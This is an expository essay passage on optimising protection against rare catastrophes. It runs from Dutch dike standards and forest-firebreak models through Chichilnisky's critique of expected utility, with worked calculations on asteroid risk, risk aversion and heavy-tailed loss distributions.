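All these calculations count only floods that come over the dike. A dike can also collapse at a lower water level, for example when water has soaked the ground beneath it. Dutch law was based on the assumption that such failures were about ten times less likely than overtopping. A national study found the reverse for many river dikes. TU Delft reports that dikes designed for a water level with a probability of 1 in 1,250 per year often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100, because of weak soil.

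Leaving out a cause of failure is far more expensive than using a wrong value for L. If the 5.83 m dike in South Holland also had a 1-in-100 chance each year of collapsing because of soft ground beneath it, the expected loss from collapse would be about 242 million guilders a year, compared with about 200,000 from overtopping. The best height would hardly change, because a higher crest does not strengthen the ground. The money should go into the base of the dike, but an optimisation based on sea levels alone would not put it there. A truly known distribution would have included soil failure from the start.

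A separate committee set the river standard in 1993 without minimising expected loss. Kind explains that it considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had damaged the landscape. For most of the coast, the Delta Committee had scaled its standards to the possible damage in each area and ignored the cost of building defences there. When Kind did the full cost-benefit analysis, he found that protection along the Rhine and Meuse should rise, while many coastal standards looked relatively high. He found no support for raising all the standards tenfold, as a second Delta Committee had recommended in 2008.

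### The standards today

Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding from any cause. Earlier standards limited only the probability that the water would exceed a design level. Economic optimisation helped to set the new standards. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, which improves on van Dantzig's model, reports that its method was the source of standards in the government's Delta Programme of 2015.

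But expected loss is only part of the basis for the standards. In January 2026, the infrastructure minister explained the current rules to parliament in *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). Under these rules, nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, after allowing for evacuation. Stricter standards apply where a flood could cause great economic damage, kill many people or disable vital infrastructure. The limit on individual risk can protect a thinly populated area where the total loss would be too small to justify the same dike on cost alone.

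All the main defences have to meet their standards by 2050. Of the 1,400 km of dike that need strengthening, 230 km meet them so far. The government reviews the standards every 12 years, and the latest review identified 36 stretches where a change could be considered. The minister proposed relaxing several of them, including two on the island of Schiermonnikoog, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Newer flood simulations had shown a lower risk of death, and earlier assumptions about evacuation had been too cautious. The minister argued that meeting unnecessarily strict standards takes money from dikes elsewhere that urgently need it.

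The islands objected. In June, the minister wrote in a second *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) that the changes were still going through the legal process and that the islands were to have safety plans with costs ready by the end of the year, in time to influence the decision. In September, the official who oversees the Delta Programme said that the country must at least double its spending on flood defences and fresh water, and that even this would not prevent all the damage from climate change (Dutch News, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026).

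## Why the optimum can still leave rare events disastrous

Van Dantzig's optimal dike makes floods very rare but no less destructive. Firebreaks limit how much each fire burns, not how often fires start, but a forester who places them to minimise expected loss will still make the rarest fires the largest.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle built a general theory around this example. The title is their term for the state of a system that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite a known hazard. Such a system copes very well with common disturbances, but its rare failures can be enormous.

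### A forest on a grid

Their forest is a grid of 32 × 32 cells, each either holding a tree or empty. One spark lands at random, and the forester knows the probability of it landing in each cell. If the spark hits a tree, the fire spreads between neighbouring trees and burns every tree it can reach. A line of empty cells stops the fire, but each of those cells could have held a tree. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree after the fire. Maximising the average yield is the same as minimising expected loss if the loss includes both burnt trees and those given up for firebreaks.

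A forester who knows only the probabilities of where a spark will land has to divide the whole forest into patches, whereas one who knew the exact cell could just leave it empty. If every cell is equally likely to catch the spark, the best patches are all the same size. Carlson and Doyle made sparks most likely near one corner and planted trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The resulting forest had small patches near that corner and large ones where sparks were rare, and its average yield was above 0.9. Random planting does much worse, because once trees fill about 59 per cent of a large grid, a single fire can cross the whole forest, and planting more trees lowers the yield.

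Carlson and Doyle describe the model as "at best remotely connected with forest management". Its advantage is that the best layout has a simple formula.

### How large each patch should be

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the formula by replacing the grid with a continuous forest. Let p be the probability per unit area that the spark lands at a given place, s the area of the patch around that place, and a the timber lost per unit length of firebreak.

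A square patch has a perimeter of 4√s. It shares each side with a neighbour, so it accounts for 2√s of firebreak. Dividing by the patch's area gives a firebreak cost of 2a/√s per unit area. The expected fire loss per unit area is ps, because a spark burns the whole patch. At each place, the forester therefore minimises

ps + 2a/√s

Larger patches increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, which happens when p = a/s^(3/2), or

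s = (a/p)^(2/3)

The same steps in d dimensions give a best patch size proportional to p^(−d/(d+1)). As in any optimal division of effort, the last metre of firebreak brings the same benefit everywhere, and here it saves, on average, as much timber as it takes up.

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger. The length of firebreak and the expected fire loss per unit area are both 10 times lower.

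Suppose a forest measures 10 km by 10 km and has firebreaks 2.5 m wide. One half is busy, and the other is so remote that sparks are 1,000 times rarer there. The formula gives this layout:

| | Busy half | Remote half |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the spark lands there | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Patches | 200 of 0.25 km² | 2 of 25 km² |
| Length of firebreak | 200 km | 20 km |
| Timber given up for firebreaks | 0.5 km² | 0.05 km² |
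| Expected fire loss | 0.25 km² | 0.025 km² |

The forester gives the remote half 9 per cent of the firebreaks, although only 0.1 per cent of the sparks land there. A fire there still burns a quarter of the forest, while a fire in the busy half burns one four-hundredth.

Cutting one of the large patches in two would halve the worst fire there, but the 5 km of new firebreak would remove 0.0125 km² of trees to save an average of 0.006 km². The forester therefore leaves the patch whole. If sparks in the remote half were less than half as common as they are, even the firebreak between the two large patches would remove more trees than it saved on average. Under the smooth formula, the optimal effort never falls to zero, but a real forest has a largest possible fire, so there is a spark frequency below which a firebreak is not worth cutting.

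Cheaper firebreaks would shrink all fires by the same proportion. Halving a shrinks every patch by 37 per cent, so the remote ones remain 100 times larger. The large fires would disappear only if firebreaks cost nothing. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, point out that the original grid model has the flaw of making firebreaks almost free. A firebreak one cell wide uses up 1/N of the cells on an N × N grid, so on a very large grid the forester can eliminate almost all fire damage by giving up a tiny fraction of the cells. Newman and colleagues avoid the problem by giving firebreaks a fixed price.

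### Why the fire sizes follow a power law

Fire sizes follow a power law if the probability of a fire of at least size s is proportional to s^(−k) for some fixed k. At large sizes, this probability falls much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve, so very large fires remain a real possibility.

The best layout produces a power law in fire sizes even when the sparks follow a bell curve. Suppose the spark density falls off around one point as a two-dimensional bell curve. Each tenfold drop in density then covers a ring of land with the same area as the last, so each ring catches a tenth as many sparks as the one inside it. The probability that the spark lands somewhere with a density below p is therefore proportional to p. The formula for the best patch makes p proportional to s^(−3/2), so the probability of a fire of at least size s is also proportional to s^(−3/2), which means that fires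 at least 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer.

If the forester had made all the patches equal, every fire would have been the same size, so the heavy tail comes from the optimisation, not the sparks. Newman and colleagues confirmed the predicted exponents in simulations on a 128 × 128 grid and on a line of 10,000 cells. They also showed that many other spark patterns give the same power law with small corrections.

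Newman and colleagues show that disastrously large fires occur even with perfect firebreaks and correct probabilities. Carlson and Doyle emphasise instead that optimised systems are fragile when someone leaves a gap in a firebreak or gets the probabilities wrong.

### The same problem without a map

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned the forest into a more general budget problem, which they call the probability-loss-resource model. Event i has probability pᵢ and receives effort rᵢ, and the efforts may add up to at most R. The loss if the event happens is

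lᵢ = (c/β)(rᵢ^(−β) − 1)

where c sets the units and β describes how steeply the loss rises as effort gets scarce. At r = 1, the loss is zero. As β approaches zero, the formula turns into −c ln(rᵢ). Minimising the expected loss gives each event effort in proportion to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

For a forest, β is 2, because doubling the density of firebreaks divides the area of a patch by four. Effort is then proportional to the cube root of probability, as in the continuous model. Other values of β describe other problems. The table compares an event with one that is 1,000 times more common. It ignores the −1 in the formula, which matters only when losses are close to zero.

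| Problem | β | Effort on the rarer event | Loss if the rarer event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing data | 0 | 1,000 times less | About 10 bits more |
| Cutting a long document into web pages | 1 | 32 times less | 32 times larger |
| Dividing a forest with firebreaks | 2 | 10 times less | 100 times larger |
| Dividing a solid with walls | 3 | 5.6 times less | 178 times larger |

In data compression, the loss is the length of a symbol's code word. Short code words are scarce because no code word may be the beginning of another, so common symbols get the short ones. A rare symbol gets very little of this resource, but its code word is only a few bits longer. When β is 1 or more, the rare event gets a growing share of the effort and still ends up worse, because a small shortage of effort does more damage.

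Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, object that the theory produces power laws only because it starts from them. It assumes that both the damage from a failure and the resources needed to contain it are powers of the failure's size. For forests this is a mild assumption, since it follows from the geometry of areas and perimeters. For other systems, someone would have to show that containment works in a similar way.

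### Comparing the theory with real fires

In real fire records, the probability of a fire of at least size s falls roughly as s^(−1/2), not as s^(−3/2). Newman and colleagues noted the mismatch themselves.

The difference affects whether large or small fires burn most of the land. With an exponent of 3/2, fires 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer, so together they burn only a tenth as much land. With an exponent of 1/2, they are only 10 times rarer and burn 10 times as much. The records clearly fit the exponent of 1/2. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) reports about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California. The largest 15, about 2 per cent of them, burned half of the total area.

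Doyle and Carlson had already obtained an exponent of 1/2 from the probability-loss-resource model, and it closely matched the sizes of 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service. In both models, the size of a fire is proportional to p^(−2/3), so the best layout is the same, but the fires are counted differently. Newman and colleagues considered a single forest, where each tenfold drop in spark density covers the same area. Doyle and Carlson treated the pᵢ as probabilities per unit of fire size, for fires of closely spaced sizes. Adding up all the fires above a given size then lowers the exponent by one, from 3/2 to 1/2.

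Manning and colleagues replied to Newman and colleagues with a third model, a strip of forest along which sparks become exponentially rarer. The forester has a fixed number of firebreaks to place. Each stretch of trees between firebreaks is only slightly longer than the one before where firebreaks are dense, but the lengths grow very rapidly where they are sparse. If one stretch has length 1 (measured in units of the distance over which the spark density falls by 63 per cent), the next three have lengths of 1.7, 4.6 and 96. Manning and colleagues calculated these figures from a slightly altered expected loss, which is easier to solve and gives the same results at both extremes of firebreak density.

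The exponent is 2 for the short stretches, as the continuous model predicts for one dimension, and 1 for the long ones, which agrees with the probability-loss-resource model. Fire records cover mostly large fires, so Manning and colleagues expect that model to fit them. In two dimensions, it predicts an exponent of 1/2.

This is a plausible reconciliation, but they worked it out only for a strip. It also requires fires of many closely spaced sizes, but a single optimised strip has only a few long stretches. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records fill the gaps between sizes because they mix fires from many forests or long periods.

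Even a perfect fit would not show that anyone or anything had minimised expected loss. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody planned the forests in their data as a whole, and that fires from before human intervention seem to follow much the same exponent. Moritz and colleagues reproduced the Los Padres curve almost exactly with a simulation of weather, terrain and vegetation that included no optimisation. The largest fires in that part of California tend to occur during hot, dry Santa Ana winds, but in the probability-loss-resource model, all differences in size come from how effort is divided. The forest model is better evidence of what minimising expected loss leads to than of why wildfires are the size they are.

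### Counting large fires as worse

In all these models, loss is proportional to area, so one fire that burns 100 km² counts the same as 100 fires that burn 1 km² each. In reality, the large fire might be worse if, for example, it wiped out a species or left a sawmill with nothing to cut.

Simkin and Roychowdhury give the best patch size when damage grows as some other power of the area. If damage grows as the square of the area, patches where sparks are 1,000 times rarer should be only 16 times larger instead of 100, with firebreaks 4 times sparser instead of 10. The rare fires are then much smaller, but each still does about 250 times as much damage as a common fire.

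Newman and colleagues made the forester risk-averse instead. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the forester values what remains at

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

and maximises the average of u for a given amount of firebreak. With α = 1, this is the same as minimising expected loss. The lower α is, the more the forester dislikes large fires, and if α is below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. In two dimensions, the best patches satisfy

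p s^(3/2) (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

The extra factor matters only for patches that cover a substantial part of the forest, because 1 − s is close to 1 for small patches. In the 10 km forest, α = −3 would shrink the two 25 km² patches to about 16 km² and leave the small ones nearly unchanged. The extra firebreaks would take up more timber than they saved on average, but only by about 0.4 hectares out of 10,000.

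Newman and colleagues also found a low price in their simulations on a 128 × 128 grid with bell-shaped sparks:

| Forester | Mean yield |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | 0.904 |
| Risk-averse (α = −3) | 0.900 |
| More risk-averse (α = −5) | 0.888 |

The risk-averse forester loses at most an extra 1.6 per cent of the forest, but eliminates fires that burn everything and makes other very large fires much rarer. With α = −3, this extra loss equals about 4 per cent of the timber that the risk-neutral forester loses to fires and firebreaks combined, and with α = −5 it equals about 17 per cent. The simulations planted trees one at a time, which gives a layout close to the best but not always the best one, so a difference as small as 0.004 is only approximate.

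Newman and colleagues warn that the price could be larger in other cases, including forests where firebreaks are expensive and the probability-loss-resource model.

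## What happens as the probability of the catastrophe shrinks to zero

If a catastrophe's loss L stays the same while its probability p falls, its contribution to expected loss, pL, falls in proportion, and someone minimising expected loss has less reason to prepare for it. Chichilnisky, an economist at Columbia University, goes further, arguing that expected utility neglects rare events however bad they are and so biases cost-benefit analysis against projects that prevent catastrophes.

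Utility measures how good an outcome is. It is loss with the sign reversed, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected loss. Her argument therefore applies directly to minimising expected loss when the probabilities are known. Her proof is correct, but there is a problem with what she infers from it.

### The lemma

Minimising expected loss ranks option A above option B when A has the lower expected loss. Chichilnisky calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, for every such pair, there is a threshold ε > 0 such that no change to their outcomes in an event with probability below ε can reverse the order.

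To show that expected utility fits this definition, she assumes that utility is bounded, so that no outcome is better than K or worse than −K. Let g be the gap between the two expected losses. Changing the outcome of A on an event of probability p moves its expected loss by at most 2Kp. If p is below

ε = g/6K

then 2Kp is less than g/3. The same goes for B. Even if both changes count against A, they close less than two thirds of the gap, and A stays ahead.

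The threshold depends on g, so it changes with the two options being compared. Suppose the town has two plans that differ only in what the rare hazard would cost if it struck: 50 million under plan A and 100 million under plan B. If the hazard has a probability of one in a million, the gap in expected loss is 50. K is 100 million, so the threshold is 50 divided by 600 million, or one in 12 million. The hazard is 12 times as likely as that, so the lemma does not cover it. The lemma still does not apply if the hazard is rarer, because the threshold shrinks in proportion. At a probability of one in a billion, the gap is 0.05 and the threshold is one in 12 billion.

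In general, if two options differ only on an event of probability p, the gap between them is at most 2Kp, so the threshold is at most p/3. The event's probability is therefore at least three times the threshold, and the lemma does not apply to the event. Expected loss still ranks the safer plan first, however small p is.

Every pair of options has a threshold, but no single threshold works for all pairs. Chichilnisky's conclusion about bias needs something like a single threshold, such as a rule that treats every probability below one in a million as zero, and her lemma doesn't provide one.

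The point matters most when effort can vary smoothly, because neighbouring options then have almost the same expected loss. The Delta Committee's figures for South Holland show how quickly the threshold falls. The table compares the best dike with lower ones, counting 1.5 per cent of the building cost as a yearly cost:

| Lower dike | Extra cost per year (guilders) | Lemma's threshold | Yearly probability of a flood that only the best dike stops |
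|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m lower | 3.3 million | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 6,200 |
| 10 cm lower | 10,000 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| 1 cm lower | 92 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 4 million |

An engineer deciding on the last centimetre of height cannot use the lemma to ignore any flood with a probability above one in 1.6 billion. This threshold falls to zero as the step between neighbouring heights shrinks to zero.

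The lemma does establish that, if losses are bounded, a sufficiently rare event cannot overturn a preference that rests on something else. Suppose plan A is better because it saves the town 50 a year on the common hazard. If every loss is between zero and 100 million, an event with a probability of one in 12 million can shift the comparison by at most 17. The event is still weighed, but 17 is less than 50, so A remains the better plan whatever losses the event brings.

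A statement close to the one Chichilnisky wants is true. When L is fixed and p goes to zero, the best effort also goes to zero, either at a cut-off or gradually, depending on the effort curve. But the optimiser reduces effort here because the expected loss is shrinking.

### The axiom behind it

Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, traces the insensitivity to an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. The axiom concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with nothing common to them all. For example, the events could be "the sea rises above 1 m", "above 2 m", "above 3 m" and so on, since no water level is above every number. Suppose someone prefers A to B, and either option is changed to give some fixed outcome, however bad, whenever the event happens. The axiom requires that the person still prefers A to B if the event is far enough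 along the sequence. Chichilnisky proves that, with bounded utility, a ranking obeys this axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events in her sense.

In Arrow's example, anyone who prefers a cent to nothing must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough chance of death. He admitted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush". For someone who counts death as a loss of $10 million, a small enough chance is anything below one in a billion. People accept a similar trade when they drive to a cheaper shop, taking a small risk of death to save money.

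Chichilnisky thinks that whether someone accepts a very small probability of death should depend on what they would get in return. Perhaps no probability is small enough to accept for a cent, but some probability might be acceptable for a billion dollars or for a drug that cures a fatal cancer.

Stefánsson (2022), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, argues that positions of this kind are hard to hold. He considers people who want as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, and who accept a related continuity axiom in "easy cases", where the outcomes are not far apart. If their preferences are transitive and they accept a weak principle about trade-offs, they cannot reject the axiom for catastrophes. This is roughly because a long enough series of small steps leads from a trivial loss to a terrible one. However, he finds that a still weaker form of continuity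 is compatible with the intuition about catastrophes.

Monotone continuity also helps ensure that probabilities are countably additive. Probabilities are finitely additive if the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, and countably additive if this also holds for an infinite sequence of events. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, explains that Leonard Savage's classic axioms for decisions under uncertainty guarantee only finite additivity, and that Arrow and others added axioms like monotone continuity to get countable additivity. Van Dantzig integrated a density to find the probability that the sea will peak between two heights, which in general can't be done without countable additivity.

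### A criterion with a term for catastrophes

Chichilnisky replaces monotone continuity with its opposite, sensitivity to rare events. Her other two axioms require a ranking to be sensitive to frequent events, and to be linear and continuous in utilities. Expected utility satisfies only these two. She proves that any ranking that satisfies all three axioms is a weighted average, with both weights positive, of an expected utility and a "purely finitely additive" measure. That measure is concentrated entirely on events that are vanishingly rare according to the ordinary probabilities.

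In her simplest example of such a measure, states of the world are points on a line, and the term equals the utility that an option approaches as one moves further out. This measure gives zero weight to every bounded stretch of the line but a weight of one to the whole line. Countable additivity rules this out, because the line is made up of infinitely many bounded stretches, whose zero weights would have to add up to one.

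Applied to sea dikes, this criterion can lead to a lower dike than minimising expected loss would. If the state is the water level, every dike of finite height fails once the water is high enough, so in the limit the loss is the full 24.2 billion guilders whatever the dike's height. The catastrophe term is therefore no reason to build higher, and it takes weight away from expected loss, which includes the floods that a dike can stop. If each term had a weight of one half, the best dike in South Holland would be 23 cm lower than van Dantzig's.

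The criterion favours only measures that reduce the most extreme losses. An evacuation scheme that halved the loss from any flood, however high, would lower the expected loss by about 99,000 guilders a year. With a weight of one in 100,000, the catastrophe term would add another 121,000 to that benefit, and it would add the same amount even if floods were a million times rarer.

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger also report that optimising the criterion is equivalent to a more familiar problem, optimising expected utility subject to a limit on the loss in a catastrophe. This version is easier to apply, but someone still has to choose the limit, just as someone has to choose the weight. No dike could meet a limit below 24.2 billion guilders.

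The new criterion has other drawbacks. For options whose utility does not approach a limit, the catastrophe term's existence depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without constructing them, so nobody can write down a general formula for the term. Chichilnisky also notes that the criterion requires redeveloping the standard calculus for finding optimal plans.

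The criterion adds nothing when the list of events is finite. Chichilnisky proves that her approach is consistent with ordinary expected utility if no event has a probability below some fixed positive number. The smallest probability in the town's three-line table is one in a million, so the new term has no effect. It also has no effect on any other finite list of hazards with known probabilities, even if the list includes an asteroid strike.

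One of her examples needs no new theory. An electricity company maximises the expected amount of power it delivers and also minimises the probability of a blackout. If the company adds these two aims together with fixed weights, it is minimising expected loss with an extra penalty for each blackout, because the probability of a blackout is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when a blackout happens and 0 when it doesn't. The company could get the same plan by minimising expected loss with a larger L.

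### Hammond's alternative

Hammond credits Chichilnisky with "heroically" trying to handle catastrophes, rare events and unforeseeable events in one framework. But he objects to giving up countable additivity, and conjectures that a different combination of ideas could keep it.

Hammond proposes giving rare events infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive ordinary number. An option's expected utility then has an ordinary part followed by a series of infinitesimal parts. The optimiser compares the ordinary parts first and uses the infinitesimal parts, in order, only to break ties. Hammond's axioms lead to this rule when the number of states is finite. Extending it to infinitely many states is part of the conjecture.

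Giving rare events an infinitesimal probability would keep them in the calculation without letting them dominate it, but it would protect against them far less than Chichilnisky wants. Someone who did this would take free precautions against a catastrophe but would not spend a cent to prevent it, because even a cent outweighs an infinitesimal expected loss.

Hammond handles catastrophic outcomes separately, using the compensation people would need to accept a higher risk. If the benefit of money has an upper limit, there can be a critical probability above which no sum is enough. Suppose a person's utility is 0 if the catastrophe happens, 0.9 now and at most 1 with unlimited wealth. No payment could then persuade them to accept a risk above 10 per cent. This critical probability is usually not tiny, so it helps little with the limit as p goes to zero.

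For events that nobody has imagined, he suggests decision trees that can be revised later. Such events do not arise when the distribution is known.

### Testing the asteroid estimate

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger's main evidence that expected values neglect catastrophes is their asteroid estimate. Their article gives a range of $500 million to $92 billion, but the upper figure is a slip. Their equations give $500 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent, $92 million at 5 per cent and $4 million at 10 per cent. The correction matters for policy because a $10 million programme that removed 5 per cent of the expected loss would be worth its cost at the 3 per cent rate but would save less than $5 million at the 5 per cent rate.

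Their calculation starts from a yearly probability of one in 100 million and a loss of $120 trillion of output in every year after the impact. Multiplying the two gives $1.2 million. They assume that no impact will happen in the next 30 years, and then add up over all later years in which the asteroid might strike and all the years of lost output that would follow. With d equal to 1 minus the discount rate, the total is

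$1.2 million × d³⁰ × (d/(1 − d))²

The square is there because discounting enters twice, once for the wait until the impact and once for the lost years after it. Halving the discount rate therefore more than quadruples the result. Their milder scenario for global warming has damage that rises to $1 trillion a year over a century and then fades over the next. Applying both formulas to lower discount rates as well gives:

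| Discount rate per year | Asteroid | Gradual global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 million | $0.9 trillion |
| 5% | $92 million | $3.7 trillion |
| 3% | $500 million | $9.7 trillion |
| 1% | $8.7 billion | $40 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1.2 trillion | $90 trillion |
| 0.01% | $120 trillion | $99 trillion |

The asteroid's expected loss varies by a factor of about 30 million across the rows, although its probability is the same in each. At a discount rate of 0.01 per cent, its expected loss exceeds that of global warming. Few economists would use so low a rate, and at any conventional rate the asteroid's expected loss is far smaller. The estimate is small mainly because a dollar lost in the distant future counts for almost nothing, and a loss certain to happen then would be discounted just as heavily.

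The loss also includes only output. Chichilnisky similarly pointed out in 2000 that if all irrigation water and farm produce in the United States disappeared, the country's GDP would fall by at most 2.5 per cent. She saw this as a symptom of the same neglect, but the example involves no probability. The figure is low because GDP is a poor measure of what a country without food would lose.

When Chichilnisky and Eisenberger do put a value on lives, they use $50,000 per person, on the grounds that people value life less when the risk of death is tiny. Using this figure in an expected-loss calculation would count the low probability twice, once in setting L and again in multiplying by p. Their total for the whole species is $600 trillion, which implies 12 billion people, far more than were alive in 2010. Treating that total as an ordinary loss, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, adds about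 $78 million to the expected loss. A value of $5 million per person would add $7.8 billion, so the value placed on a life can easily matter more than everything else in the estimate.

Their new criterion instead multiplies the $600 trillion by an assumed weight of one in 100,000, which gives $6 billion. They compare this with $66 trillion for catastrophic global warming and conclude that the world should spend $170 million a year on asteroids, about a tenth as much as on preventing global warming. But $6 billion is one 11,000th of $66 trillion, so their rule implies spending about $155,000 a year, less than the $3.9 million they report as current spending. With a weight of one half, the asteroid would count for $300 trillion, and they agree that spending on that scale would be absurd.

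They end with a better argument, that spending should rise as far as it can usefully be turned into protection, and cite experts who put this level at perhaps ten times current spending. Setting that level requires judging how much protection the next dollar buys, as someone minimising expected loss would also do.

### When the loss grows as the probability shrinks

The lemma assumes a bounded loss, which Chichilnisky defends as the standard way to avoid gambles with an infinite expected value. Without this assumption, pL goes to zero as p falls if L grows more slowly than 1/p, but increases without limit if L grows faster than 1/p.

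Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that expected utility gives unacceptable answers at both plausible and low levels of risk aversion. At plausible levels, even a catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project, which they call the "tyranny of catastrophic risk". At low levels, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability goes to zero, which Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected utility theory and the tyranny of catastrophic risks*, call "negligence".

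The standard family of utility functions shows where the two regimes come from. A society that consumes c has utility

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where η measures relative risk aversion. The higher η is, the more it hurts to lose a given amount when little is left. If normal consumption is 1 and the catastrophe reduces it to c, the loss is

L = (1 − c^(1−η))/(1 − η)

When η is below 1, L cannot exceed 1/(1 − η), even if nothing is left, so pL goes to zero with p, as in Chichilnisky's lemma. When η is above 1, L grows without limit as c approaches zero.

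Suppose that rarer catastrophes are worse, so that one with probability p leaves only a fraction p of normal consumption. A one-in-a-million catastrophe then leaves a millionth. The next table gives the share of its consumption that the society would give up to be rid of the risk, using logarithmic utility for η = 1:

| Risk aversion η | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 | Limit of pL |
|---|---|---|---|
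| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.0002% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69% | 0.0014% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 97% | 99.9% | Infinite |

With η = 2, L is 1/p − 1, so pL approaches 1 as p shrinks, and the society would pay about half of what it has however rare the catastrophe. With η = 3, it would pay nearly everything, and the rarer the catastrophe, the more it would pay. Buchholz and Schymura argue that there can be an ethical case for limiting what people should pay to avoid such risks. They also observe that most alternatives to expected utility are meant to give catastrophes more attention, which could make the tyranny worse. Chichilnisky's extra term does this for measures that help in the limit.

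Besides high risk aversion, the tyranny requires catastrophes to keep getting worse as they get rarer, and quickly enough to dominate at every probability. If the catastrophe always leaves the same positive fraction of consumption, L is fixed and pL goes to zero for every η. A society with η = 3 that might lose 99 per cent of its consumption has an L of about 5,000, compared with 1 for a total loss of consumption under risk neutrality. But at a probability of one in a billion, the risk is worth only about 0.0005 per cent of consumption. In the table, η = 1.5 would still give a limit of zero, because L would grow only as fast as 1/√p.

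In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find that a similar dilemma arises well beyond expected utility theory. Approaches they call "timid" limit how far larger stakes can make up for smaller probabilities. These approaches tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and they can make a choice depend on events in distant places and times that the choice cannot affect. "Reckless" approaches set no such limit, and they have problems once payoffs can be unbounded or infinite.

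Events whose probability shrinks to zero can still matter even when utility is bounded. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, study a person who chooses an investment or policy once and then lets its results compound over a long time. As the horizon grows, the shares of good and bad years will almost certainly be close to their expected values. Yet the best choice generally depends on an unusual mix of years whose probability shrinks exponentially. This mix has more bad years than expected if η is above 1, and more good years than expected if η is below 1.

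This happens because p and L both change exponentially. Suppose wealth starts at 1 and either doubles or quadruples each year, with equal probability, and the loss is 1 divided by final wealth, so it always lies between zero and 1. Over 1,000 years, histories in which wealth doubles rather than quadruples in more than 62 per cent of the years have a total probability of about one in 100 trillion. They still account for 99.9 per cent of the expected loss, because the person ends up so much richer in typical histories that the smaller loss outweighs the higher probability.

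Chichilnisky's lemma holds in this example too. The expected loss is about 10⁻⁴²⁶, so any better investment improves on this one by at most that much, and the threshold is even smaller. Eden and colleagues cite her call to build the fear of catastrophes into expected utility theory, and reply that over long horizons the theory already produces this fear without a new axiom. They take no position on whether people ought to choose this way.

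## When rare events dominate the average or make it infinite

Most hazards discussed so far have had one probability and one loss. Many real hazards can cause a wide range of losses, from a flooded cellar to a flooded province. How much the largest losses contribute to the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

### How much of the expected loss lies in the tail

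The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, a power law with a smallest loss m. The probability of a loss above x is (m/x)^α, and a lower exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1), and the average among losses above x is αx/(α − 1). If a fraction q of events causes losses above x, those events therefore carry a share qx/m of the expected loss. Since x/m = q^(−1/α), that share equals

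q^(1−1/α)

The table compares three Pareto distributions with an exponential one, the thin-tailed shape that van Dantzig used for sea levels:

| Distribution of losses | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst 1 in 10,000 | Share from worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.6% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.10% | 0.0015% |

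At α = 3, the worst 1 per cent of events account for a slightly smaller share of the expected loss than under the exponential distribution. The effect of the heavier tail appears only among even rarer events.

These shares are the weights used to divide effort between remedies. Suppose the worst 1 per cent of events need one remedy and all the others need another. If both remedies follow the inverse effort curve, the best effort on each is proportional to the square root of its weight. The remedy for the worst 1 per cent then gets 18 per cent of the budget at α = 3, 25 per cent at α = 2 and 58 per cent at α = 1.1.

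The exponent also determines how rare an event can be and still matter to a planner. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests a test, using the example of a building code that sets how far houses must be from an earthquake fault. The planner first finds the best distance counting only earthquakes with a yearly probability of at least 1 per cent, then lowers the cut-off to 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes but settles down, Nordhaus calls this "weak tail dominance". If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, he calls this "strong tail dominance", and there is no best distance.

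If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the worst 1 in 10,000 events account for 1 per cent of the expected loss. With α = 1.1, the worst 1 in 10²² events account for the same share. The expected loss is finite in both cases, but in the second no simulation that draws events at their natural frequency would come near it.

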